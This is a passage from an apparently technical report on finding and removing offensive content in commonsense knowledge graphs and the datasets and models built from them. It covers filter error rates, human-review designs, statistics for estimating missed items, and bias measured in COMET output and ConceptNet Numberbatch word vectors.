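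Developers usually train these filters on sentences or social media posts. *HatePrototypes* (2025) describes four common collections of hateful and offensive posts, with average lengths between 20 and 32 tokens (words or pieces of words). A triple often has only three or four words. It lacks most of the clues in a post, such as tone, a person being addressed, or an earlier sentence that clarifies the meaning. Converting it to a sentence doesn't add those clues, and the result may be unlike anything in the training data, since few people would write "lawyer is related to dishonest".

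Running the filter again on the finished question and all of its accepted answers gives it more context, but a text filter still can't take the photograph into account.

### Harmless text that filters remove

The best-known evidence on wrongful removal comes from C4, a huge collection of web pages for training language models. Its makers discarded every page that contained any word on a blocklist originally written to keep crude words out of a search engine's suggestions. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) examines 100,000 of the discarded pages. A program sorted them into 50 groups by topic. Only 16 groups, with 31 per cent of the pages, were largely sexual. Other groups were about science, medicine, law and politics.

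The blocklist also affected some groups of people more than others. It was more likely to remove pages that mentioned sexual orientation than pages that mentioned race or ethnicity. In a small sample, 22 per cent of the discarded pages mentioning "lesbian" and 36 per cent of those mentioning "gay" were inoffensive or not sexual, and several were about subjects such as same-sex marriage. The researchers also used a program to estimate each page's dialect. They found that the blocklist had removed 42 per cent of the pages in African American English and 32 per cent of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2 per cent of those in White-aligned English. They recommend against using blocklists to build datasets from web pages.

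Those percentages don't apply to triples, because a long page is much more likely than a triple to contain a listed word. But a blocklist could still remove the same kinds of content. The C4 blocklist included "sex", so it would delete an invented triple such as (chromosome, CapableOf, determine sex). A builder who deletes every match could lose much of the graph's biology and medicine without noticing.

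Newer filters also block harmless medical text, some much more often than others. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), a small version of Llama Guard 3 blocked 6.4 per cent of harmless clinical questions, while Google's ShieldGemma blocked 1.3 per cent. Both blocked more than 98 per cent of the harmful ones. OpenAI's moderation service blocked almost no harmless questions but caught only 46 per cent of the harmful ones.

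### How newer filters handle veiled insults

Many of the worst common-sense triples contain no forbidden word, so the most relevant recent tests use hateful sentences without slurs, swearing or open insults. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, ran five filters on such sentences from HateCheck, a public set of short test sentences. They also used harmless look-alikes, such as sentences that quote hateful remarks in order to condemn them. These are the results for English:

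| Filter | Veiled hate missed | Harmless look-alikes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Word list | 60.7% | 52.7% |
| Toxicity classifier | 42.1% | 51.8% |
| Qwen3Guard, small | 15.0% | 41.3% |
| Qwen3Guard, larger | 8.6% | 26.2% |
| PolyGuard | 0.7% | 60.7% |

The word list did worse than guessing, since it flagged 39 per cent of the hateful sentences and 53 per cent of the harmless ones. Many of its correct flags came from words such as "gay" and "black", which also caused false flags. A longer version of the list missed fewer of the hateful sentences (45.7 per cent) but flagged more of the harmless ones (70.2 per cent). PolyGuard missed almost nothing but flagged most of the harmless sentences that resemble hateful ones.

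A common-sense dataset should produce fewer false flags than this, because facts about bridges or butter don't look like hate speech. The three guard models were also used outside their intended task of judging requests to chatbots. The researchers have an interest in the result, since they all have roles at a company that develops systems for detecting harmful behaviour. Still, the ranking of the filters is plausible, and the larger Qwen3Guard beat the smaller one on both measures.

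English results can be a poor guide to other languages. The Hindi in the test set is in Latin letters, as is common online, but the word list's Hindi entries are in the Devanagari script. The list therefore missed all of the veiled hate in Hindi, though it also flagged no harmless sentences. The larger Qwen3Guard missed 77.1 per cent of the Hindi hate and 63.4 per cent of the Arabic. ConceptNet covers many languages, so a builder who tests a filter only in English could easily overestimate its protection.

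Results elsewhere vary a great deal:

- In *HatePrototypes*, a small Llama Guard 3 model classified only about 53 per cent of posts correctly in one collection of veiled hate. About 65 per cent of that collection is not hateful, so a program that never flagged anything would have done better.
- Language models with ordinary prompts caught between 42 and 59 per cent of veiled hate in *Improving Implicit Hate Speech Detection via a Community-Driven Multi-Agent Framework* (2026), while a system of several cooperating models caught 75 per cent.
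- Rahman and colleagues found that a model with 120 billion parameters detected only 101 of 202 toxic conversations, although it passed all 696 harmless ones.
- GPT-4o-mini classified 98.7 per cent of the English HateCheck sentences correctly in *Toxicity Red-Teaming* (2025). It also agreed with human judgements on 93.25 per cent of 400 other items.

GPT-4o-mini's high score doesn't necessarily conflict with the weaker scores. The full HateCheck set includes openly hateful sentences as well as veiled ones, and it has been public since 2021, so it may have been in the model's training data.

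Llama Guard 4, which Wu and Khosla used, seems to flag items sparingly. According to *Exstill* (2026), it flagged 6.8 per cent of the items in a test for false alarms, the fewest of any guard model in the comparison. But in English its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 13 to 15 points lower than that of one of the developer's own models. If the developer's figures are right, Llama Guard 4 suits someone who wants to delete flagged items automatically and can tolerate more misses, but it is less suitable for a dataset for children.

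None of these tests used common-sense triples, and most measured hate or toxicity, so they provide little evidence about how well filters catch sexual jokes. Many of the models were also small or old, and a current large model with a carefully written policy may do much better. The builder can test this by running such a model on several hundred triples that reviewers have already labelled.

Those labels may also improve a weak filter. *HatePrototypes* averaged a model's internal representations of labelled hateful posts and, separately, of harmless ones, then classified each new post by which average it was closer to. On the two collections of veiled hate, this raised the small Llama Guard model's accuracy from about 53 to 64 per cent and from about 52 to 74 per cent. The averages used 500 examples of each kind, but 50 worked nearly as well in tests with other models.

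### Combining filters with people

How the review is arranged can matter as much as which filter is used. In an invented example, a builder has 20,000 triples, 200 of them inappropriate. The filter flags 80 per cent of the inappropriate triples and 5 per cent of the harmless ones. Reviewers take ten seconds per triple, recognise 90 per cent of the inappropriate ones they read and never remove a harmless one.

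| Arrangement | Triples people read | Hours per reader | Inappropriate triples left | Harmless triples lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter deletes whatever it flags | 0 | 0 | 40 | 990 |
| People check only the flags | 1,150 | 3.2 | 56 | 0 |
| People check the flags and 2,000 unflagged triples | 3,150 | 8.8 | 52 | 0 |
| People read everything, then recheck what the filter flags | About 21,000 | 58 | 6 | 0 |

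Checking the flagged triples leaves slightly more inappropriate ones than automatic deletion, because reviewers clear a few by mistake, but it keeps 990 harmless ones for about three hours' work. Reading everything leaves by far the fewest inappropriate triples, but the figure of six is optimistic because it assumes that people and the filter miss different triples. Both are likely to overlook politely worded stereotypes, so the true number would be between six and 20.

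Adding a sample of unflagged triples to the review removes very few bad ones directly, but it shows what the filter misses. In this example, the sample would contain about four inappropriate triples. If all four were jokes about priests, the builder could revise the policy and run the filter again on the whole set.

For very large collections, some form of filtering first is the only practical choice. Rahman and colleagues had a model label 124,757 conversations, then used a second program to predict which labels were wrong. Two people took about 16 hours to read the 1,874 conversations it flagged. At that pace, reading everything would have taken more than 1,000 hours. They changed 169 labels, 155 of them on toxic conversations that the model had labeled harmless. Checking only the conversations the model labeled toxic would have missed all 155.

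It is therefore worth having people check doubtful passes as well as flags, but finding those passes takes care. In an earlier test, the researchers found only 14 per cent of the model's errors by asking it how confident it was, and only 5 per cent by looking for disagreements with a second language model. Their own program, which used the model's ratings of features such as rising tension and indirect criticism, found 69 per cent. This is a reason to be wary of relying on a second model alone, although an auditor with different instructions might do better.

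The researchers then read 5,000 conversations that the program had not picked out. Of the 4,800 that the model had labelled harmless, four were toxic. At that rate, the roughly 122,000 such conversations in the collection would include about 100 toxic ones. The final dataset has 946 conversations labelled toxic, so the filter and the reviewers together probably missed around one toxic conversation in ten.

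Reviewers should not know what the filter decided. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, asked 410 crowd workers to label themes in conversations about subjects such as vaccination. The workers' majority decisions matched 40 per cent of GPT-4's labels when the workers could not see them, and between 81 and 87 per cent when they could. Seeing the labels didn't make the workers faster, though they spent some of their time on an extra question about the suggestions. Reviewers who are given only flagged triples can guess the filter's decision, so it helps to mix in unflagged ones.

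Showing reviewers the filter's suggestions also affects any test of the filter. Schroeder and colleagues found that GPT-4's average F1 score rose from 0.47 to 0.79 when they measured it against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. A builder who tested a filter against such labels would think it was much better than it is.

When people read everything, the filter can provide an independent second label. Ocampo, Caselli and Ceolin (2026), in *When Hate Meets Facts*, had a person and a language model separately label whether each claim was worth fact-checking. A second person settled the disagreements without knowing which label came from the model. Even the best-matching model's labels matched the first person's on only about 59 per cent of the claims (kappa 0.365), so the second person still had many disagreements to settle. Judging whether a claim is worth fact-checking is harder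 than spotting an obscenity. On common-sense triples, the labels should match far more often, because most of the triples are plainly harmless.

For a dataset the size of FVQA 2.0, people can read every question, so the filter should run afterwards as a check on their work. For hundreds of thousands of triples, it is better to filter first with a low threshold, then have people read the flagged triples and a random sample of the rest. In either case, a word list for obscenities and a language model for stereotypes would complement each other well. The builder should record the word list, the model's exact version, the policy and the threshold, because changing any of them could change the standard applied to the next batch.

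## Estimating what the review has missed

Lin and colleagues accept that a "small number" of inappropriate examples may remain in FVQA 2.0, but the 200 or so triples that their annotators removed are no evidence that the number is small. Reviewers who remove 200 bad triples may have started with 205 or with 400. The number left depends on their recall, the share of bad triples they caught:

remaining = removed × (1 − recall) ÷ recall

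If a review removes 200 bad triples, about 11 remain if its recall is 95 per cent, 50 if it is 80 per cent, and 200 if it is 50 per cent.

Reviewers are poor judges of how much they have missed. Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, describe a 1985 experiment in which experienced lawyers believed their keyword searches had found at least 75 per cent of the relevant documents in a case, when they had found about 20 per cent. The share missed also varies widely between reviewers. *Increasing the efficiency of study selection for systematic reviews* cites an earlier comparison in which people who screened medical studies alone missed a median of 5 per cent of the relevant ones, with a range of 0 to 58 per cent.

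Most dataset builders don't measure what their review has missed. According to *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023), only 18 per cent of publications about human-annotated datasets gave any error rate.

### Reading a fresh random sample

The most direct check is to have someone new carefully read a random sample of the examples that passed the review. The share of inappropriate examples in the sample estimates the residual rate, which is the share in the whole dataset.

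A sample with no bad examples doesn't prove that the dataset has none, but it does limit how many there could plausibly be. If a share p of the dataset is inappropriate, the chance that one randomly chosen example is fine is 1 − p, and the chance that n of them are all fine is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95 per cent limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

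p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. For a clean sample of 300, the limit is 1 per cent, or about 28 of the 2,820 questions in FVQA 2.0. If the dataset had more bad questions than that, more than 95 per cent of samples of 300 would contain at least one.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were claiming complication rates of zero. They applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb from an injured blood vessel. The true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 for a larger series, or 12 in 100 for a smaller one. A dataset builder who reports that a second reading found nothing should therefore say how many examples it covered.

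If the sample does contain bad examples, a different number replaces the 3. The table below shows these numbers, from *Confidence limits for the expectation of a Poisson random variable*, applied to a sample of 300 from 2,820 questions.

| Bad questions in the sample | Number to divide by 300 | Upper limit on the rate | Estimated total | Upper limit on the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 1.0% | 0 | 28 |
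| 1 | 4.74 | 1.6% | 9 | 45 |
| 2 | 6.30 | 2.1% | 19 | 59 |
| 5 | 10.51 | 3.5% | 47 | 99 |

Finding two bad questions therefore doubles the limit. Removing those two still leaves about 17 others among the 2,520 questions that nobody has reread.

The rule of three doesn't hold if reviewers fix the two items and then draw new samples until one is clean. A dataset with a residual rate of 1 per cent has about a 5 per cent chance of producing a clean sample on any one draw, and about a 40 per cent chance of producing at least one in ten draws. The published record should include every sample, even those that failed.

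The sample also has to be random. Questions from the same triple tend to be good or bad together, so reading every question about 50 photographs is less informative than reading the same number of questions from across the dataset. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* recommends at least 500 examples, or the whole dataset if it is smaller. A clean sample of 500 would lower the limit to 0.6 per cent, or 17 questions, and would take less than three hours to read at 20 seconds per question.

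The readers of the sample will miss things too. If they recognise only 80 per cent of the bad questions, the limit for a clean sample of 300 rises from 28 questions to about 35. They shouldn't know the earlier decisions, just as they shouldn't know a filter's flags, so the sample should include some removed examples. Ahmadia and colleagues recommend that the readers then see the original decisions, go back over any disagreements, and log each change of mind.

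In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback object to using the upper limit as a cautious default. They argue that this caution can backfire in later decisions, and that it is "better to be candid than conservative". For example, a builder who plans for 28 remaining questions after a clean sample is planning for a near-worst case. They prefer a Bayesian estimate, which combines the sample with a prior, the builder's earlier belief about the rate. Choosing the prior is difficult, because two common priors meant to be neutral give averages of about 9 and 5 remaining questions for the same clean sample. A prior based on evidence, such as an earlier audit of the same sources, would be better than either. The rule of three is easier to explain and check, so it makes sense to publish its upper limit, clearly labelled as one.

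### What a sample can't find

Lawyers use the same kind of sample to check whether they have missed relevant documents, but people can misread a low rate as a sign that few remain. In one patent case, a company sampled 2,397 of the documents that its searches and reviewers had passed over and found two relevant ones, a rate of 0.08 per cent. Favro (2023), the court-appointed official, applied that rate to all 662,502 such documents in *Order Addressing the Parties' Dispute re Elusion Testing and Additional Search Terms* and estimated that about 530 relevant ones remained. Because the sample contained only two relevant documents, the upper limit would be about 1,700.

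A single new search then found 28 relevant documents, none of which had been in the sample. The result is consistent with the estimate of 530, because a random sample of that size has about a 90 per cent chance of missing any particular 28 documents, though Favro took it as a reason to doubt the sample. The sample gave a rough estimate of how many documents were missing, but finding them took a targeted search. Dataset builders need both random samples and targeted searches, so any bad example in a sample should prompt a search for others like it.

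A low residual rate doesn't show that the reviewers caught most of the bad questions. If 1 per cent of the 2,820 remaining questions are bad, the reviewers missed about 28. They caught 93 per cent of all the bad questions if they had already removed 400, but only half if they had removed 28.

### Comparing two reviewers' finds

Two reviewers who read the same triples independently provide another estimate with almost no extra work. The method, capture-recapture, comes from ecology, where biologists catch and mark some animals, release them, and count how many in the next catch are marked. Here, a triple that the first reviewer flags counts as marked.

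Suppose the first reviewer finds 150 bad triples, the second finds 140, and 110 are the same. These numbers are invented. The second reviewer found 110 of the first one's 150, or 73 per cent. If the second reviewer also found 73 per cent of all the bad triples, then 140 is 73 per cent of the total:

total = first reviewer's finds × second reviewer's finds ÷ finds in common

150 × 140 ÷ 110 ≈ 191

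Together the reviewers found 150 + 140 − 110 = 180 different triples, so they missed about 11. Even if the method's assumptions hold, the standard error is about 4, and the true number could easily be 5 or 18. At FVQA 2.0's average of 1.7 questions per triple, 11 triples would produce about 19 questions.

For small counts, Chapman's version of the formula is more reliable. It adds 1 to each of the three counts and subtracts 1 from the result. In the example above, it also gives 191. *Coverage of the national surveillance system for human Salmonella infections, Belgium, 2016-2020* uses it to estimate how many cases went unreported.

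The two volunteers who checked FVQA 2.0 worked independently, so they presumably had the counts needed for this calculation. If the paper had reported how many inappropriate triples each volunteer found, and how many both found, readers could have replaced "a small number" with an estimate.

### Why the estimate is usually too low

Capture-recapture assumes that all bad triples are equally easy to find and that one reviewer's finds don't depend on the other's. Neither assumption is likely to hold, because both reviewers will spot an obscenity and both may miss a politely worded stereotype.

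Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a graph has 100 obscene triples and 100 subtle stereotypes, and that each reviewer finds 95 per cent of the obscene triples and 30 per cent of the stereotypes. Each reviewer flags 125 triples, and both flag about 99 of the same ones. The formula gives an estimated total of 157, or about seven missed, but the reviewers missed 49. The obscene triples create a large overlap, which makes the reviewers look more thorough than they were.

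Estimating the two kinds separately solves the problem in this example, because each estimate then equals the correct total of 100. Real stereotypes also vary in how easy they are to spot, so splitting them by kind will reduce the error but not remove it. Splitting won't help with insults that neither reviewer recognises.

Evidence from software engineering supports this. Engineers have used capture-recapture since 1992 to estimate how many faults remain after an inspection, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam (1995), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, concluded that the method underestimates this number because inspections don't fully meet its assumptions. Briand, El Emam and colleagues (1997), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software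 Inspections*, tested six versions of the method on documents with known faults, which professionals at NASA had inspected. The estimates were generally too low, and no version was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. With four or five, the recommended versions had typical errors of 5 to 16 per cent.

Most dataset builders have two reviewers, so they should treat the figure of 11 as a probable minimum. More elaborate models don't remove the uncertainty. *Regularization approaches in clinical biostatistics* describes a literature review for which one model estimated that 82 articles were missing and another estimated 127.

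The estimate can also be too high. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), which applies the formula to links in mathematical texts, identifies two causes. One is that the two searches tend to find different things. If one reviewer concentrated on slurs and the other on sexual content, their lists would overlap little, and they would seem to have missed a great deal. The other cause is false matches. If one list is complete and correct but only 80 per cent of the other is correct, the estimated total will be 25 per cent too high.

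False matches matter here because reviewers disagree about what is offensive. In the earlier example, two reviewers each flagged 100 triples and agreed on 44. The formula would estimate that they missed 71, but many of the unmatched flags may be differences of opinion. The builder should first settle every disputed triple under the written criteria, then count how many of the confirmed bad triples each reviewer originally flagged.

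Neither a fresh sample nor capture-recapture can correct for gaps in the review criteria. If the instructions don't mention insults about disability, readers may pass all of them, and both estimates of what the review missed will then be too low.

### Planting known bad items

A builder can measure recall more directly by hiding known bad items among the rest. According to Briand and colleagues, Mills introduced this idea to software testing in 1972, before anyone in the field compared what two testers had found.

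Suppose the builder plants 50 bad triples, and the reviewers catch 45 of them along with 200 bad triples that were already in the data. Their recall on the planted triples is 90 per cent. If their recall on the real ones is the same, they have missed about 22. But 50 triples is a small test, and the 95 per cent range for recall is about 78 to 97 per cent, so anywhere from 7 to 56 could remain.

The main weakness of planting items is that they tend to be easier to find than real ones. Briand and colleagues cite Musa's criticism that engineers struggle to create faults like naturally occurring ones. A builder asked to invent offensive triples will probably think of obscenities first. If recall on the real offensive triples is only 70 per cent, 86 remain instead of 22.

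Real triples from the pilot or the audit are better test items than invented ones, especially if they include stereotypes and, for finished questions, insulting pairings with photographs. They are still a little too easy to catch, because somebody has already noticed them. Reviewers should know that the set contains test items, but not which ones. The builder needs a list of the test items' identifiers and a program that deletes them all before release, or the check will add offensive content to the dataset.

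### Sampling the risky parts more heavily

An average residual rate gives a mild innuendo about a banana the same weight as an obscenity attached to a photograph of a real woman. If the worst items are rare and mostly in one part of the dataset, a simple random sample will probably miss them. It is better to sample by source, relation or subject, as in the audit of the graph, and to read more from the risky groups. Ahmadia and colleagues consider this unnecessary for most legal reviews unless there is a specific reason to expect differences between groups, but the audit can provide such a reason.

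The following counts are invented:

| Group | Questions kept | Questions read | Bad | Rate | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About people | 600 | 300 | 4 | 1.3% | 8 |
| Other questions from Verbosity | 220 | 100 | 1 | 1.0% | 2 |
| Everything else | 2,000 | 200 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

The weighted estimate is about 10 bad questions, or 0.4 per cent of the dataset.

Reading more of the risky questions leaves less time for the others. By the rule of three, if the 200 questions read from the last group are all clean, there could still be up to 30 bad ones among the 2,000. That may be acceptable if anything bad there is likely to be mild. In this example, reading the other 300 questions about people would take less than two hours, so there is little reason to rely on a sample of them.

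### When the residual rate is low enough

Generated datasets have no accepted threshold for offensive content. Legal practice, the closest comparison, has no fixed standard either. Favro mentions 2 per cent as an example of a rate at which the parties might agree to stop searching. Ahmadia and colleagues reject any universal target and want the parties to agree, before the review starts, on criteria based on what is at stake. Dataset builders should also choose the threshold before they see the sample, and decide what they will do if the sample fails.

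The sample has to be large enough for a good dataset to pass. A dataset with a residual rate of 0.3 per cent has a 59 per cent chance of failing a rule that allows no bad questions in a sample of 300.

For a research benchmark, an upper limit of 1 per cent bad questions seems reasonable. Its users are adults who mostly look at scores, and 28 bad questions in 2,820 can change a system's accuracy by at most one percentage point. Reviewers should, however, read every question about an identifiable person, because a low overall rate does not help the person pictured in a bad one.

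For training data, the number of bad examples matters as well as the rate, because generated training sets can be very large. At a rate of 0.1 per cent, a million examples include 1,000 bad ones. To show that the rate is below 0.1 per cent, reviewers need to read a sample of 3,000 and find no bad examples, which takes about 17 hours. A large project can spare that time, and a sample of this size is a reasonable minimum if the public will talk to the trained system.

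A product for children needs a much lower rate because children see the questions themselves. If 10,000 children each answer 20 questions a day, a rate of 0.1 per cent exposes them to about 200 bad questions a day. Showing that the rate is below 0.01 per cent would take a clean sample of 30,000 questions, more than ten times the size of FVQA 2.0. For a dataset that small, it makes more sense to have at least two more people read every question, which would take each of them about 16 hours, and to plant items to check that they are paying attention. If the dataset is too large for that, the builder can give children only the part that people have read.

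## What trained systems repeat to users

An offensive or sexual example that reviewers miss reaches a user only if a system learns it, the user's input triggers it, and no later check blocks it. Lin and colleagues warn that systems trained on FVQA 2.0 may show users inappropriate content. Their experiments measured how often systems answered correctly and did not count offensive answers, so the warning is a judgement.

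An invented example shows how the steps combine. Suppose a system answers 100,000 questions a day, and one in 1,000 touches on something in a bad example. The system gives the bad answer half the time, and an output filter stops 80 per cent of bad answers:

100,000 × 0.001 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 10 bad answers a day

Halving the number of bad examples in the training data would roughly halve the number of offensive answers users see, and a filter that stops 90 per cent of those answers would cut it to about a tenth. The hardest number to estimate is how often users will touch on a bad example, because some people will deliberately look for offensive answers.

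### Fixed answers, retrieved triples and free text

Some systems choose from a fixed list of answers. The original FVQA dataset has 1,129 different answers, which one person could read in about three hours. Reading the list would catch any slur in it, but not an ordinary word that is insulting as the answer to a particular question, such as "woman" for a question about what carries loads. In these pairs, the crude wording is usually in the question, so a user would have to type it first, and the system's answer would then confirm the insult.

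Other systems, including some that Lin and colleagues tested, retrieve triples for a language model to use in writing the answer. If the system also displays a bad triple as evidence, the user sees it word for word. These systems are the easiest to repair, because deleting a triple keeps it out of all later searches.

A system that writes freely can produce offensive sentences that match nothing in its training data, so reading the data can't rule them out. Other systems can also use its output. *Conversational Multi-Hop Reasoning with Neural Commonsense Knowledge and Symbolic Logic Rules* (2021) describes a conversational system that queries COMET, the model that produces new triples, for everyday background knowledge, such as the fact that people pour coffee before they drink it. A bad completion from COMET could therefore influence a reply to someone who has never heard of ConceptNet.

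### What COMET produced about groups of people

The most direct evidence comes from *Lawyers are Dishonest?*, which tested two systems that generate free-form text. For COMET, the researchers combined each of 329 target words with each of the model's 34 relations and kept the ten highest-ranked completions for each pair, producing about 112,000 statements.

The completions linked Mexicans to poverty and Muslims and Filipinos to terrorism, and one defined "ladies" with a sexual slur. The classifiers labelled about 37 per cent of the statements positive or negative by sentiment and 22 per cent by regard (how favourably a statement portrays a group), compared with 4.5 and 3.4 per cent for ConceptNet itself. Across religions, an average of about 25 per cent of statements had negative regard.

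Much of that gap may come from the test. ConceptNet contains only what its sources supplied, whereas the test required ten completions from COMET for every combination, including what a nationality "causes", which has no sensible answer and which few users would ask. Lower-ranked completions also tend to be worse. When Bosselut and colleagues tested COMET on ATOMIC, a graph of everyday causes and effects, human judges accepted 77.5 per cent of completions when the model gave one and 56.5 per cent when it gave ten. A system that shows only the best completion would probably repeat fewer strange claims about groups, though the audit doesn't break down its results by rank.

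The labels are also unreliable. On COMET's statements, the regard classifier agreed with human raters 71.6 per cent of the time, and the sentiment classifier only 59.2 per cent. The slurs and the links to terrorism are therefore much stronger evidence than the exact percentages based on these labels.

### Stories about groups of people

The other system writes short stories. In *A Knowledge-Enhanced Pretraining Model for Commonsense Story Generation*, Guan, Huang and colleagues (2020) turned triples from ConceptNet and ATOMIC into sentences such as "telephone is used for communication". They trained GPT-2, a language model from 2019, on these sentences and then on a collection of five-sentence stories.

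Mehrabi and colleagues wrote 30 templates for opening lines, such as "People are talking about what they think of ___", and filled them with the target words. The resulting prompts, about 3,000 in all, produced 12,000 sentences. For some religions, up to 60 per cent of the sentences were negative. In a story prompted by a line about Hindus, the narrator tried to convince people that Hinduism was wrong and ended up in a fight. Prompts about Germany and Korea led to flattering stories.

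The prompts invited opinions, so these percentages are probably higher than ordinary use would produce. They also rest on little text, an average of about 36 sentences, or nine stories, per target, and one quarrel can make a whole story negative. Still, a user could get the story about Hinduism without asking for anything hostile.

### Whether the graph or pretraining was responsible

COMET started from GPT, the predecessor of GPT-2, so both systems had learned from a large amount of ordinary text before they were trained on triples. The audit reports no test of plain GPT or GPT-2 on the same prompts, either in its main text or in its appendix. Without that test, nobody can tell how much of the offensive output came from ConceptNet.

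The story generator's negative text could have come from at least four sources: GPT-2's original training data, 605,000 ConceptNet triples, 709,000 ATOMIC records and 98,162 stories. The ConceptNet triples all came from Open Mind Common Sense, where the maintainers found vandalism, so ConceptNet is one plausible source.

There is some evidence that pretraining affects what COMET produces. Bosselut and colleagues also trained a version from scratch, without GPT's pretraining. On ATOMIC, people judged 49.5 per cent of its completions plausible, compared with 56.5 per cent for the pretrained version. The test did not measure whether the completions were offensive.

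### Retraining COMET on filtered triples

In the closest thing to a controlled test, Mehrabi and colleagues removed triples that their classifiers had labelled positive or negative and retrained COMET on the rest. Crowd workers then rated about 1,000 completions from each version of the model, with three workers per completion. Below, "neutral" means that a worker found neither prejudice nor favouritism in the completion, and "valid" means that a worker accepted it as common sense.

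| Targets | Neutral, original | Neutral, filtered | Valid, original | Valid, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origins | 55.7% | 60.2% | 41.0% | 30.1% |
| Religions | 43.5% | 51.8% | 55.5% | 45.4% |
| Genders | 56.4% | 58.9% | 63.9% | 60.3% |
| Professions | 57.0% | 62.2% | 72.7% | 73.0% |
| All | 55.8% | 60.5% | 55.8% | 49.9% |

Filtering reduced the share of non-neutral ratings from 44.2 to 39.5 per cent, or by about a tenth. If the 1,000 completions count as the sample, the standard error of the change is about 2 percentage points, so the improvement is probably real but could be much smaller or larger. The classifier results barely changed, with neutral regard rising from 78.2 to 78.6 per cent and neutral sentiment from 62.6 to 63.2 per cent.

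Most of the polarised output therefore remained after the flagged triples were removed. Likely sources are pretraining and the prejudiced triples that the classifiers missed. Even the regard classifier finds only about 70 per cent of prejudiced triples. The experiment can't separate the two sources, but it suggests that filtering the graph in this way won't remove all polarised output from a system.

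The filter also made COMET's treatment of religions less even in one respect. The variance of neutral sentiment between religions rose from 69 to 104, even though the average share of neutral statements improved slightly.

### Why this filter reduced quality

Valid completions fell from 55.8 to 49.9 per cent after filtering, whereas ConceptNet's maintainers removed slurs in release 5.8 without a significant change in benchmark scores. The two filters removed very different things, which may explain the different results.

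Mehrabi and colleagues removed both favorable and unfavorable triples, using classifiers that often mistake harmless triples for prejudiced ones. Their description implies that the filter covered all of COMET's training triples, not just those about groups. If so, it would have removed ordinary facts such as (exercise, Causes, good health) and (fire, Causes, damage), two invented examples. COMET needs triples like these to learn about cause and effect, whereas it would learn little about everyday life from the offensive links that ConceptNet's maintainers removed.

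The results by category fit this explanation, though they don't prove it. The sentiment classifier labelled about 9 per cent of ConceptNet's triples about professions as positive or negative, but only about 2 per cent of those about origins. If losing facts about the groups themselves had lowered quality, it should have fallen most for professions. Instead, quality held steady for professions and fell by 11 percentage points for origins.

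The tests also differ, since ConceptNet's benchmarks test word meanings and could easily miss a change in the quality of new triples. The maintainers' result therefore doesn't prove that removing slurs won't make a model like COMET worse, although a large decline seems unlikely. A builder can limit the risk by having people review the flagged triples and deleting only those they confirm are inappropriate.

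### Word vectors trained on the graph

ConceptNet also reaches users through ConceptNet Numberbatch, a set of word vectors, which are lists of numbers that are similar for words with similar meanings. Numberbatch combines the graph with vectors that other projects trained on large amounts of text, so it can pick up bad associations from both.

The hateful synonyms that ConceptNet's maintainers reported in 2020 came from the graph. A search tool that uses the word vectors to find similar words might suggest a slur to someone who typed an ordinary word for a group of people.

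Text from the web contributed other prejudices. In ConceptNet's *How to make a racist AI without really trying*, Speer trained a simple program to score sentences by sentiment, using GloVe, a popular set of word vectors learned from web pages. "Let's go get Italian food" scored 2.04, and the same sentence about Mexican food scored 0.39. Speer had already seen a similar program rank Mexican restaurants lower than their reviews justified, because web pages often use "Mexican" near "illegal".

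ConceptNet's *You weren't supposed to actually implement it, Google* reports similar associations in Perspective API, a public, Google-linked tool for detecting abusive comments. In Speer's tests, the tool rated the sentence about Italian food 9 per cent likely to seem toxic and the one about Mexican food 29 per cent. Speer first thought that the tool used word vectors and later corrected this, but maintained that it had learned the same biases. The case shows how an association in training text can affect a score that a website uses to moderate comments, though it doesn't involve ConceptNet's triples.

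Word vectors also pick up sexual associations from web pages. According to ConceptNet's 2017 announcement, so much of the web is pornography that words such as "girlfriend", "teen" and "Asian" acquire associations unsuitable for a product. Reviewing every triple in the graph would not remove these associations, because they come from the web text.

Since April 2017, the maintainers have adjusted Numberbatch to reduce such biases. They listed words that should differ by gender, such as "mother" and "father", and words that shouldn't, such as "homemaker" and "programmer". They then changed the numbers so that the unwanted difference was close to zero, and tested the result on other words. They had no similar lists for ethnicity and religion, so they weakened the links between names of groups and words of praise or blame. The adjustment reduced accuracy on their benchmarks by about 1 per cent.

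Sweeney and Najafian, in *A Transparent Framework for Evaluating Unintended Demographic Bias in Word Embeddings*, tested the vectors independently. They trained a program to recognise negative words and then applied it to the names of groups. If pᵢ is one group's share of the total predicted negativity and t is the number of groups, then:

bias = sum over all groups of pᵢ × ln(t × pᵢ)

The result is zero if every group has the same share. For two groups with shares of 80 and 20 per cent, it is about 0.19. The table also includes Speer's test of first names, which divides the variation in sentiment between ethnic groups of names by the variation within them. Lower is better in every column except accuracy.

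| Vectors | Bias by nationality | Bias by religion | Speer's name test | Sentiment accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.6225 | 0.3692 | 13.0 | 95.0% |
| word2vec | 0.1945 | 0.1026 | 15.6 | 94.3% |
| Numberbatch | 0.0102 | 0.0291 | 3.8 | 97.5% |

Numberbatch is the fairest of the three on these tests and the most accurate at sentiment analysis. To explain this, Speer emphasises the adjustment, while Sweeney and Najafian credit the mixture of sources. Neither tested the two separately, so the reason is not certain.

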